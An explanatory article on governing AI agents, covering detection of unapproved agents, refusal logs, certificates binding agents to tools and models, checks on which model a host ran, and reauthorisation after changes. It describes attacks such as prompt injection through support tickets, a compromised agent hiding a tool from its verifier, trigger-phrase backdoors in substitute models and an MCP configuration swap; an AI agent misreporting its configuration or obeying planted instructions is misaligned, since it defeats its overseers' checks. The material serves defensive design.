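Overlooking an agent matters more if it can create others. In a simple model in *Detecting Shadow AI*, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially if the company retires a smaller share each month than existing tools add, and the company can't deliberately retire tools it hasn't found. In the paper's example, existing tools add 10% each month. If the company retires 5% a month, the number keeps growing, but if it retires 15%, the number settles at ten tools per employee. These figures are invented, and the paper's authors know of no measurement of how quickly such tools reproduce.

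### Comparing code, deployments and credentials

Every search method misses some agents, so Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing several. A scan of the company's code finds programs that create agents, deployment records show which agents are set to run, and the login system has a record of the credentials it has issued. The software then tries to match the three sets of findings.

The mismatches are more useful than a combined list. An agent that appears in all three places is probably one that the company already manages, while an agent that appears in only one or two needs an explanation:

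- Code without a deployment is usually harmless. It may be an abandoned prototype, and Oswal and Cadeddu don't regard it as a governance problem.
- A running program with a credential but no matching code is much more worrying. Someone may have built it outside the company's normal process.
- A deployed agent without a credential of its own may be using an employee's login.

A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but many will have innocent explanations. If the shop buys an agent from a supplier, for example, the agent's code won't be in the shop's files. Matching is also difficult because the same agent may have a different name in each source, and Oswal and Cadeddu don't explain how they would connect the names.

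Their code scanner is still not connected to their running system, and they report that another component, which was supposed to verify records, verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The scanner could fail unnoticed in the same way. An empty list of mismatches might mean that the company has registered every agent or that the scanner is disconnected, so it would be wise to plant an unregistered test agent and check whether it appears on the list.

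### Learning from refused actions

Companies also need to discover actions that their policies don't cover. Oswal and Cadeddu's system blocks any action that nobody has defined and logs the attempt. Suppose the refund agent tries to export customer records before anyone at the shop has written a rule about exports. The system blocks the export and lists the action for an operator, who can define it and then decide whether any agent may take it.

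The log keeps one row for each type of action in each organisation, however many times agents attempt it. A person who sees an error message will probably stop, but an agent may try again thousands of times. If every attempt added a row, an agent stuck in a loop could fill the log with copies of the same failure.

The log stores the names of an action's parameters, such as "customer email" and "destination", but not their values. Because the action has no definition, nobody has determined which of its details are sensitive, and an export request could contain customers' personal data. Oswal and Cadeddu gave the table no column for values, so a programming error can't store one there. If logging fails, the action is still refused.

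These choices make the log useful for improving a policy but poor for investigating an incident. An operator could see that an agent attempted an undefined kind of payment, but not whether it was for 60 euros or 60,000. Two agents that attempt the same action share a row. Oswal and Cadeddu say that the system attributes attempts, but they don't explain how it tells the two agents apart. The protections also depend on where the action names come from. An agent that could invent its own might still fill the table, or put a customer's name in an action name.

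An agent's attempt to do something is also weak evidence that the policy should allow it. The refund agent might try to export records because an attacker put that instruction in a support ticket. Defining the action is still useful, since the shop can then write an explicit rule against it, but an operator who permits every action that appears in the log lets the agents set their own limits.

The refusal log is running in Aurite's private pilots, unlike the code scanner. Oswal and Cadeddu don't report how many missing actions it has revealed or what operators did about them.

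## What does a signature on an agent prove?

A registry entry doesn't show whether the agent making a request still matches what someone approved. A signature can help because it travels with the agent, so the payment system or the parcel company can check it when a request arrives.

What a signature proves about an agent depends on which data the signer included. Some signatures cover only the agent's key, while others cover its published description, code, or tools and their permissions. A signed statement that ties an agent to an owner, an approved configuration and limits on its authority could be called a governance signature, though the field has no agreed term for it.

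### Signatures over a key

In the simplest case, the shop issues a certificate for the refund agent's public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. Otsuka and colleagues describe one design in which the signature covers details of the request, such as its address and time, so a thief who copies a request can't reuse it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the key in hardware, so that an attacker might still trick the agent into making a harmful request but couldn't trick it into handing over its key.

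These are good protections against impersonation, but the whole configuration can still change. Some systems also inspect the running program before they issue a certificate, for example by checking the hash of its software package. A modified package then gets no certificate. But the refund agent's export tool is on an MCP server and its model is hosted by a supplier, so the check covers neither.

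*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) simulated two organisations whose agents send each other requests. Each attack was run on five language models, and a panel of other models judged the outcomes. In three of the attacks, someone swaps the agent's model, replaces a tool or rewrites its instructions, and the agent still passes every check of its key and certificate. The system stopped all of these attacks when it also checked the agent's configuration, but without that check it stopped none of the model swaps, 81% of the tool replacements and 27% of the instruction rewrites.

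The 27% is the share of attempts in which the agent's model refused to follow the new instructions, and a shop should not rely on such refusals. The tool check is also weaker than its perfect score suggests, because it compares the names of the tool's module and function and would probably miss new code under the old names.

### Signatures over a description

Signing an agent card protects the information that callers use to reach the agent. *Card signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that an attacker who altered a card could redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have. An encrypted connection protects the card only in transit, whereas the signature still works after a registry has stored the card and passed it on.

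The card leaves out the agent's tools on purpose. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents should be able to work together from declared capabilities without sharing their plans or tool implementations. This is reasonable for a directory, since the shop may not want the parcel company to know how its agent works. But because the tools aren't on the card, its signature stays valid when the agent gains the export tool.

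### Signatures over program code

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes an agent's program part of its identity. The paper's system, BAID, derives an agent's identifier from a fingerprint of its code, a hash of its profile, its owner's identifier and a name. The profile includes the owner's identity and limits on the agent's behaviour. If someone steals the agent's key and uses it with different code, the code won't match the identifier.

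To let an outsider check which code is running, BAID uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that this program gave this output, without revealing its private inputs. BAID first proves that the operator's face matches the owner's stored template, and then that the agent's profile matches the hash on a blockchain. After that, it produces a proof for each turn of the conversation, and each proof also verifies the one before it.

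Making the proofs takes much longer than checking them. On an ordinary laptop chip, the face match took 15 seconds to prove, the profile check 31 seconds, and each of three conversational turns about 38 to 40 seconds, for a total of more than two and a half minutes. Checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds.

Zhou objects that an agent's code doesn't change when the agent finds a new tool on an MCP server, so BAID would miss the refund agent's export tool. The objection is mostly right. The agent's owner could list the permitted tools in the profile, so that changing the list would change the hash. But if the server's owner adds a tool and nobody edits the profile, both fingerprints stay the same. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) builds on BAID with a broader configuration hash, in which the designer may include the model's weights, the instruction template and the policy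 on tool permissions.

Zhou's speed comparison with BAID is less reliable. Zhou says BAID proves the language model's entire computation, taking about 120 seconds per interaction, and claims that an alternative proof is about 690 times faster. But the BAID prototype that Lin and colleagues measured calls the language model as a remote service and proves only the computation of the program around it. The two proofs also establish different things, since Zhou's shows only that two outputs are similar.

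### Signatures over tools and permissions

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes signatures for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. One signature covers both the skill's content and its manifest, so nobody can put a different script under an approved manifest. The software running the agent blocks any tool call that needs a capability not declared for the skill. It also rejects an older signed version once it has encountered a newer one, which stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known flaw. But each signature covers one skill, and an agent may load several.

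Zhou's "capability-bound certificate" covers the agent as a whole. It adds the fields below to X.509, the format of ordinary web certificates. The entries for the refund agent are invented.

| Field | What it contains | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder and parent | Identifiers of the agent and of whoever certified it | The agent; the shop |
| Public key | The key for checking the agent's signatures | The agent's key |
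| Model | Provider, model and version | The version the shop approved |
| Tool manifest | Each tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions | Read orders; draft emails; refund up to 50 euros |
| Trust constraints | Most sensitive credentials allowed, levels of sub-agents, permitted models, maximum request rate | Payment credentials; one level; one model; 100 requests an hour |
| Reproducibility | How closely a repeat run of the model should match the original | A stated level of similarity |
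| Validity | Start and end times | Three months |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over the other fields | Signed by the shop |

None of these fields covers the agent's standing instructions. If the 50-euro limit is in the refund tool's permissions, raising it changes the manifest. But if the limit is only in the instructions, someone can raise it to 500 euros and the certificate will still match. Nguyen and Husain include a hash of the instructions, which seems safer for an agent whose limits are partly set there.

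To create the manifest hash, the software puts the list of tools into a standard order and format and computes a single hash from it:

H_cert = SHA-256(standard form of every tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions)

When the agent requests access, the software does the same with the tools the agent has at that time, which gives H(t). The agent gets access only if H(t) = H_cert. Conversations and stored preferences aren't part of the calculation, so the agent can serve thousands of customers under one certificate.

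### The export tool meets the four checks

Suppose the owner of an MCP server adds the export tool, and the refund agent then asks for the credential that opens the customer database. Zhou's verifier would go through these steps, any of which can end in refusal:

1. **Certificate chain.** The verifier follows the certificates from the agent back to an issuer it trusts, checks every signature, and confirms that no certificate grants more authority than the one above it. The refund agent passes, because nobody has touched its certificate.
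2. **Tools.** The verifier computes the hash of the agent's current tools. The list now has four tools instead of three, so the hash doesn't match, and the verifier refuses the request.
3. **Sensitivity of the credential.** If the shop had issued a new certificate that included the export tool, the verifier would go on to check whether the agent may use credentials as sensitive as those for the customer database.
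4. **Revocation.** Finally, it would check that nobody had withdrawn the certificate.

The second check stops the export, but because one hash covers the whole list, the agent also loses access to the payment system and can't pay even a 20-euro refund. Anyone who can add a tool to the server could stop the shop's refunds this way. The shop could avoid this by filtering the server's tools, so that only approved ones reach the agent and enter the hash.

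Zhou is also unclear about when access returns. The formal statement denies access permanently after a mismatch, but the algorithm only compares the current list at each check. Under the algorithm, the agent would regain access as soon as the export tool disappeared. This makes it easy to recover from a mistake, but a tool could also come and go between checks without the verifier detecting a mismatch.

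### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent can certify sub-agents of its own, though not people or companies. Zhou requires each sub-agent's constraints to stay within its parent's:

- It may not use more sensitive credentials than its parent.
- Its limit on further levels of sub-agents must be lower than its parent's, so every chain eventually ends.
- Its permitted models must all be on its parent's list.
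- Its maximum request rate may not be higher.

Suppose the refund agent certifies a sub-agent to translate customers' letters. If the refund agent may make 100 requests an hour, the translator may make at most 100. But the rule applies to each sub-agent separately, so ten translators could each have a limit of 100 and together make 1,000 requests an hour.

The constraints also don't include tools. As written, the rule would let the refund agent certify a sub-agent with an export tool that the refund agent lacks, as long as the refund agent may use credentials as sensitive as those for the customer database. The sub-agent would pass all four checks, because its tools would match its own certificate. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou's principle that a person or organisation must authorise any change in what an agent can do.

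Adding tools to the rule would be hard. Otsuka and colleagues agree that each step of delegation should narrow the permitted actions, but they find no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and no common vocabulary for comparing permissions across services. A program can easily check that 80 requests an hour is less than 100, but it is much harder to check whether "manage customer contacts" at one company allows more than "export records" at another.

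### Proving a property without showing every tool

A verifier needs the full list of tools to compute the manifest hash. The shop can share this list internally, but if the parcel company had to verify the hash, it would learn which products the shop uses and perhaps how its refund process works.

Zhou's alternative is selective disclosure using BBS+ signatures. The issuer signs the certificate's contents as a series of separate values. The agent can then reveal some of them and prove that it holds a valid signature over the whole series. It can also prove statements about hidden values, for example that its model is one of two approved models, without revealing which. For its tools, the agent proves that the hash of its current tool list matches the signed hash.

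The parcel company could therefore learn, without seeing the refund agent's list of tools, that a trusted issuer certified the tools and that the list hasn't changed. But it couldn't judge the tools for itself, so it would have to rely on the issuer's judgement.

Verifying this proof takes about 13.8 milliseconds, roughly 142 times as long as the 97 microseconds for an ordinary certificate. Creating the proof takes another 14.7 milliseconds. Most of the verification time comes from the type of signature rather than from hiding values, since verifying a BBS+ certificate with every value visible still takes 12.3 milliseconds. Zhou puts a typical tool call at 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the delay would be tolerable for requests from other companies. There is little reason to accept it for requests within a company.

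### What the tests measured

Zhou built a research assistant from a coordinating agent and four specialists, all calling real Claude models. Each run included seven tool calls that passed through the checks. The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%.

The checks and records added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. Writing records took 91% of that added time, so checking certificates and tools took very little. The percentage is small partly because the language models are slow. Zhou estimates an overhead of 0.1% to 1.2% for a single tool call, which is a better guide for an agent that makes many quick calls.

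Zhou's summary applies the 0.02% figure to pipelines of 5 to 20 agents with real models, but the measurement comes from the pipeline of five. Zhou tested larger pipelines with simulated tools, and the added time rose from 6.9 milliseconds with 5 agents to 30 milliseconds with 20, roughly in line with the number of records. The system seems unlikely to slow down sharply as pipelines grow, but Zhou didn't measure the percentage for 20 agents doing real work.

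The system also detected all seven attack scenarios in the five-agent pipeline. The certificate checks caught five of them, which involved unapproved or altered tools, a model other than the one on the certificate, and sub-agents without proper authority. A check of the records caught someone altering them. In the remaining scenario, an agent with a valid certificate returned output that its declared model hadn't produced. The system noticed this only after the run, when it repeated the agent's work, so Zhou's claim of real-time detection applies to six scenarios at most. (Whether such repetition can reliably identify a model is a separate problem.)

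Zhou ran the same scenarios against OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, and OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does. Neither detected any of them. This shows a gap in these tools, but the result was predictable because OAuth doesn't examine an agent's list of tools and OpenTelemetry doesn't sign its records.

Nine further attacks were automated unit tests, which feed an algorithm a prepared case and check its answer. Zhou cautions that these tests check whether the algorithm is correct, not whether it can resist real attackers. The seven scenarios have much the same limitation, because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, and most of the attacks break a rule that the verifier checks. A real attacker would look for something the certificate doesn't cover, such as the agent's instructions.

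### When the signature is valid but the agent isn't safe

The manifest is weakest for closed tools. For an open-source tool, Zhou hashes the source code. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the hash covers only the tool's public description (its name, version and interface). After the shop approves a closed export tool, the supplier could therefore change it to keep a copy of every customer record without changing the description or the hash. Zhou suggests that repeating the agent's work could reveal a change in behaviour, but a tool that secretly keeps a copy may return the same result as before.

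Zhou would also let a certificate cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, so that the signer doesn't have to issue a new one after every update. This saves work, but the signer then approves code that they have never seen and that the supplier may not have written yet.

Even with open tools, the check depends on an accurate report of the agent's current configuration. If the agent's own software supplies the list of tools, a compromised agent could submit the three approved tools and leave out the fourth. Selective disclosure makes this harder to notice, because the agent computes the hash itself and the verifier never sees the list. Zhou's claim that any change of tools invalidates the proof assumes that the agent hashes the tools it actually has.

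Nguyen and Husain's simulation has no separate party that might lie, so its check runs in the same process as the agent and compares values directly, without a signed report. In their full design, the agent's organisation sends a signed report to the organisation receiving the request. The signature would show who made the report and that nobody altered it on the way, but the receiver would still have to trust whoever took the measurement.

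*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes between proving an agent's identity, proving that a policy permits its request, and proving which software is running. A system might do the first two without the third, and the paper treats linking all three as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the shop can at least take the list of tools from a component outside the agent. Zhou also built a small proxy that checks each call between an agent and its MCP tools, and it handled about 8,200 calls a second in a demonstration. A proxy like this can record which tools the servers offer without asking the agent, though it would miss any tool the agent reaches by another route.

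A configuration can be approved and correctly reported but still be unsafe. Neither system stops an agent from following instructions that an attacker has planted in a support ticket. Nguyen and Husain treat such attacks as a separate problem, and Zhou's records help investigators trace an attack only after it has happened.

The person who signs may also be careless or malicious. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) considers an insider who signs a manifest that openly grants everything a harmful skill needs, so that every check passes. The paper argues that such an attack is at least conspicuous, because the insider has signed a list of the capabilities involved. That list would help an investigation, but it would help prevent the harm only if someone read it first and understood what the tools could do together. A manager at the shop might approve the export tool without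 remembering that the agent also drafts emails. The agent could then email the customer database to a stranger, and the signature would show which manager had approved the tool.

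## Can a verifier tell whether the signed model is the one that ran?

The certificate that Zhou proposes names a provider, a model and a version. The verifier compares these with what the agent reports, so it catches an agent that reports using a different model. But suppose the shop's certificate names a large, expensive model, and the company hosting that model sends some of the refund agent's requests to a smaller one. The agent's key, tools and certificate stay the same, and the agent signs the smaller model's answer as usual. The verifier can tell from the signature that the agent sent the answer, but not which model computed it.

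Hosts have a reason to substitute a smaller or compressed model, because it costs less to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. The outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with those weights. Mismatches can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that for weeks stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely words, although a certificate naming the model would have been accurate throughout.

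### Hardware, repetition or proof

Secure hardware isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the verifier compares the hash with an approved one. Zhou considers this the strongest option because it gives a definite answer instead of a probability. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and its supply chain, and most commercial model services don't offer such hardware. The certificate would also need to contain a hash of the model, and Zhou's contains only the model's name and version.

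The verifier could instead re-run the model on the recorded input and compare the outputs. This requires the same model, an authentic record of the input, and permission to read it, which matters if the input is a customer's letter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a verifier who already has the answer can process all of it in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of checking at three to five times higher than that of generation, and the verifier can check just a sample. Zhou argues that full checking takes at least as much computation as the original task, so at most half the computing budget can go to useful work, but this seems too pessimistic for language models.

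If the shop repeats its request through the same host, it can catch an agent that lies about which model it called, but not a host that has replaced the model for everyone, because both answers would come from the replacement. To catch the host, the shop needs its own copy of the model or answers that it saved before the change. For the refund agent, it could save some answers when it approves the configuration.

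A host can use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular set of weights produced a given output from a given input. The verifier needs neither special hardware nor a copy of the model, but it must know which weights to expect. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the verifier compares a fingerprint of the weights with the fingerprint for the announced model.

BAID's proofs cover only the program around the model and, according to Zhou, take about 120 seconds per interaction. Proving a model's own computation took longer in older systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

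Proving times are falling quickly. Those in *Sable* (2026) work out to roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a model with 32 billion weights. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a newer graphics processor (GPU). *Sable* lacks the zero-knowledge property that would keep the weights secret, so suppliers of closed models would probably reject it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that hides the weights. Without a GPU, proofs are still slow even for tiny models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 104 seconds for only 16 tokens of text.

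| Remedy | What the verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer, its supply chain and the published hash of the model | Special processors at the host |
| Re-running | The reference copy of the model and the recorded input | Another pass through the model for each output checked |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof system and the published fingerprint of the weights | Seconds to minutes of computation per answer |

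Some methods require less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the host commits to a compact record of the model's internal activity before it learns which parts the verifier will inspect. This adds at most 2.1% to the host's work when it processes 32 requests together. A dishonest host could produce a convincing record by running the real model alongside the substitute, but then using the substitute would save it nothing.

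### Why an honest re-run can differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model always chose the most likely token, yet gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that a correct re-run on a different type of GPU may not match the original exactly.

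A host can remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the hardware and software so that honest runs match bit for bit, and the verifier only has to test for equality. *Vosti* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that its software gives equal answers to equal requests, whatever else the server is doing. *MarginGate* (2026) found that swaps were rare and happened at near-ties, so it repeats only the doubtful steps, which were 15% to 19% of the total on two open models. All three methods depend on the host adopting them.

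Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. Their method uses the way that many systems choose a token. The system gives each candidate token *i* a score,

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature (the amount of randomness) and g_i is a random number generated from a seed. The system chooses the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers and check an answer as follows:

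1. Give the reference model the prompt and the host's complete answer.
2. At each position, calculate every candidate's score, given the host's own preceding text.
3. Measure the gap between the highest score and the score of the token that the host chose. If the choices agree, the gap is zero.
4. Average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the range for honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the model's working memory alone. It can therefore detect such subtle changes across a batch of refund letters, but not in a single short one.

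The verifier needs the weights, so an outsider can't use the method on a closed model. The host must also let customers set the seed. If it doesn't, customers can still check answers generated at temperature zero, but a dishonest host could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a verifier re-runs n prompts and every output passes. Let p be the share of all prompts on which the model that ran would fail the check. Each check then passes with probability 1 − p, and if the prompts are independent, the probability that all of them pass is

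(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely an unbroken run of passes becomes. At confidence 1 − α, Zhou rules out every p for which this probability is below α. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = α, which gives

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, so 50 passes limit p to 8.8% (Zhou gives 8.9%) and 200 passes limit it to 2.3%. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of passes, so reaching 0.1% would take about 4,600.

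The result applies only to prompts like the ones tested. The verifier must draw them at random from the agent's real work, the host must not recognise them as tests, and the model must not change afterwards.

Even then, the bound limits how often outputs differ, but not how much harm the differences do. A substitute model could behave normally except when a letter contains a certain phrase, and then approve any refund. If one letter in 10,000 contains the phrase, 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of including one. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it in every letter they send. Zhou calls the bound a "probabilistic safety certificate" and says it limits the attack's impact to a small share of requests, but that holds only if attackers send the same mix of requests as everyone else.

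A passing output may also be harmful, because the check measures similarity. A decision to refund 450 euros instead of 150 changes one character.

Zhou tested hidden behaviours of this kind by training them into three open models. Re-running detected about 99% of the substitutes with ten prompts. But the training had changed almost everything the models wrote, and the average similarity between their outputs and the originals' was 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that re-running catches crude tampering, and Zhou leaves stealthier substitutes to future work.

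### Nine models and one threshold

To test how repeatable models' answers are, Zhou sent 100 prompts covering six types of task to nine models from seven companies. The requests went through OpenRouter, which gives access to many suppliers' models, with the temperature set to zero. The main measure, CharMatch, counts the positions at which two answers have the same character and divides by the length of the longer answer. An extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it, so two answers with the same meaning can score very low.

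| Model | Average similarity between its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The average similarity was 0.538 for answers from the same model and 0.114 for answers from different models, but Kimi K2.5's answers resembled each other only slightly more than answers from different models did. If OpenRouter sent repeated requests to different hosts, some of the variation may come from the hosts and not the models.

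The size of the study is also unclear. Nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions make 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400 without explaining the difference.

To turn similarity scores into a pass or fail, Zhou chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the share of same-model pairs that pass minus the share of different-model pairs that pass. The index is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. The best threshold for CharMatch was 0.146, with an index of 0.572, so the two error rates (same-model pairs that fail and different-model pairs that pass) add up to 42.8%. If the errors were evenly split, each rate would be about 21%. Zhou's security proof assumes that at most 2% of different-model pairs pass. If 2% passed, about 41% of same-model pairs would fail.

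This makes the bound hard to use, because the bound requires every check to pass. An honest model that failed 21% of its checks would pass fifty in a row less than once in 100,000 attempts. The error rates are averages over all nine models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would presumably do far better. The method looks more practical for a highly repeatable model than for most of the others.

Choosing a threshold for each type of task doesn't solve the problem. Zhou suggests 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose, but the average similarity between different models is 0.114, so a typical substitute could write the refund agent's letters and still pass. Zhou incorrectly states that this average is well below even the prose threshold. Zhou also proposes flagging an output if it fails any of four measures, which would catch more substitutes but also produce more false alarms.

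Zhou cites the 98% match rate from Karvonen and colleagues as support for re-running, but the two methods differ. Karvonen and colleagues check each token against the host's own preceding text, so one swapped word doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Zhou generates a whole new answer, which can diverge permanently after one swapped word. This difference in method probably explains much of the difference between their results.

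### Services that return only text

Newer models have replaced many of the nine that Zhou tested, and the ranking may not hold for them. Several later papers test for substitution in services that return only text. *One Token Is Enough* uses an everyday question with a one-token answer and compares the distribution of answers with the one expected from the claimed model. A host would struggle to recognise such a question as a test.

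*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with hosts that substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. The method first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which affect all the answers, and then counts the individual answers that are still unusual for the claimed model. According to the paper, it detects even low rates of substitution with few queries. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) casts more doubt on tests that rely only on outputs or style, and examines summaries of the model's reasoning instead.

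Testing a service over many requests could give the shop good reason to change supplier. It is much less useful in a dispute over one 400-euro refund, because a service that usually runs the right model may not have run it that time.

### One unverified agent in a chain

Suppose a translation agent translates a customer's letter, a refund agent decides what to pay, and a reply agent writes back to the customer. Nobody can check which model the translation agent used. A verifier re-runs the refund agent on the recorded translation and gets the same decision, so the refund agent did its own work correctly. But if someone swapped the translation agent's model, the translation might say that a parcel never arrived when the customer wrote that it was late. The reply agent could also pass its check while announcing a refund that nobody should have approved.

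Zhou proves the general result by working along the chain. If one agent's computation can't be verified, neither can the next agent's input, and checking the next agent shows only that it processed that input faithfully. The same reasoning applies to every later agent. A missing record of what one agent sent to another has the same effect. In either case, nobody can trace the later outputs back through verified steps to the person who set the task, though the outputs may still be correct.

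Zhou recommends putting highly repeatable models in the middle of a chain and less repeatable ones at the end, where no other agent depends on them. This makes checking easier, but a repeatable model can make the same mistake every time, and the best translator may not be the most repeatable. The alternative is to add a checkpoint after the unverified agent, such as secure hardware, a second run or a person. For the refund, the person would have to compare the translation with the original letter, because approving the decision from the translation alone would still mean relying on the unverified agent.

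The theorem treats each agent as either verifiable or not, but sampled checks leave some uncertainty at every step. If each of the three agents passes 50 checks, the shop can be 99% confident that any given agent diverges on at most 8.8% of its inputs. For the whole chain, it can be 97% confident that at most 26% of runs include a diverging step. Lowering that 26% to about 9% would require roughly three times as many checks of each agent.

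## Which changes to an agent need a new authorisation, and from whom?

In 2025 the code editor Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server only once, even if someone later changed what the server would run. According to the security company Tenable, Cursor tied the approval to the server's name and not to the contents of its configuration. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, states that an attacker who could edit an approved configuration file in a shared code repository could replace a harmless command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without a new prompt. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3. heise online's *MCPoison* attributes the warning about the flaw to another security company, Check Point.

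An approval tied to an agent's name stays valid however the agent changes. Tying it to the agent's exact contents prevents this, but then even correcting a typo requires a new approval. Most companies will want something in between, so they will have to decide which changes require a new one.

### What can change

The refund agent's four changes affect its instructions, permissions, tools and model. Changes can also affect:

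- its memory, if the agent stores a note that a certain courier often loses parcels and relies on it in later claims;
- its sub-agents, if it starts to send letters to a translation agent;
- the policy itself, if the shop changes the rule on which refunds a person must review.

Staff usually edit the instructions, permissions and policy, and a company can require them to wait for approval. Suppliers change models and tools on their own schedule. The agent may add to its memory or find a new sub-agent in the middle of a task. So a rule that relies on someone requesting approval will cover staff edits but miss many of the other changes.

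An approval can also become outdated even if the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives several reasons, including a failed security control, conditions that the agent's tests didn't cover, and an owner who has become less willing to take risks. If the shop tested its refund agent in an ordinary month, a courier strike could bring kinds of claims that the tests didn't include.

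### Exact match

Under exact match, an approval covers one configuration and ends as soon as anything in it changes. Software computes a hash of the approved configuration, as Zhou's verifier does for the list of tools, and compares it with a new hash at each check. This requires no judgement about whether a change is important, so an attacker can't get a harmful change through by disguising it as a minor one. An exact match on Cursor's configuration file would have detected the swapped command, but not a change to a program that the file pointed to.

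The rule treats reductions in authority the same as increases. Lowering the refund limit from 50 to 20 euros or removing a tool ends the approval, just as raising the limit to 500 euros does. A shop that lowered the limit during a wave of fraud could accidentally switch off refunds altogether.

The number of approvals could also become unmanageable. Suppose an agent has ten components and each changes once a month. Exact match would require 120 approvals a year, or 12,000 for a company with 100 similar agents. People who face that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them, which would bring back much of the problem that Cursor had.

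### Comparison of authority

Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes comparing what the agent may do before and after a change. In this design, called ACCA, the owner declares a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. The agent's effective authority is the part of the ceiling that current evidence justifies:

effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

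F stands for the process of turning evidence into permissions under the company's own policy, rather than a fixed formula. The result must stay within the ceiling. One authority is within another if it is no more permissive in any respect, including the permitted actions, their value, the right to delegate and the need for human approval.

Evidence includes test results, security reports and monitoring data. It counts only if it is valid and applicable. A test result is valid while it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable while the conditions it was based on still hold. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the shop's old test results are still valid, because the tests really took place, but they may no longer be applicable, because the tests were run on the previous model.

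Suppose the shop's ceiling allows refunds of up to 50 euros, and its policy lets the agent pay them without supervision only if tests show that it handles them reliably. When the model changes, ACCA would work as follows:

1. The software follows a graph of recorded dependencies, starting from the model. The graph leads to the test results, then to the claim that the agent handles refunds reliably, and then to the permission to pay them.
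2. It checks the test results and finds that they are valid but not applicable.
3. It works out which claims still have enough evidence. The claim about refunds doesn't.
4. It applies the shop's policy. The agent may still read orders and draft emails, but a person must now approve each refund.
5. It compares this authority with the previous one. Because they differ, it gives the new authority a new version number, and any refund approved under the old number needs a fresh decision before the agent pays it.

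If the new model then passes the tests, the agent can regain its permission without anyone changing the ceiling.

If the comparison finds no difference, the agent keeps its authority, so a change may need a check but not a new authorisation. Some changes expand authority in one respect and reduce it in another. For example, the shop might raise the refund limit to 100 euros but require a person to approve everything above 30. The agent could then make an 80-euro refund with approval, but a 40-euro refund that used to be automatic would need approval too. Neither the old authority nor the new one includes all of the other, and Shajari also counts this as a change of authority.

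How well this works depends on the scope assigned to each piece of evidence. If the shop ties its test results to the exact wording of the instructions, the results no longer apply after someone corrects a typo, and ACCA becomes almost as strict as exact match. If it ties them only to the model, they still count even after someone completely rewrites the instructions. The software also can't follow a dependency that nobody recorded. Shajari acknowledges that filling gaps in the graph and detecting unknown changes are still research problems.

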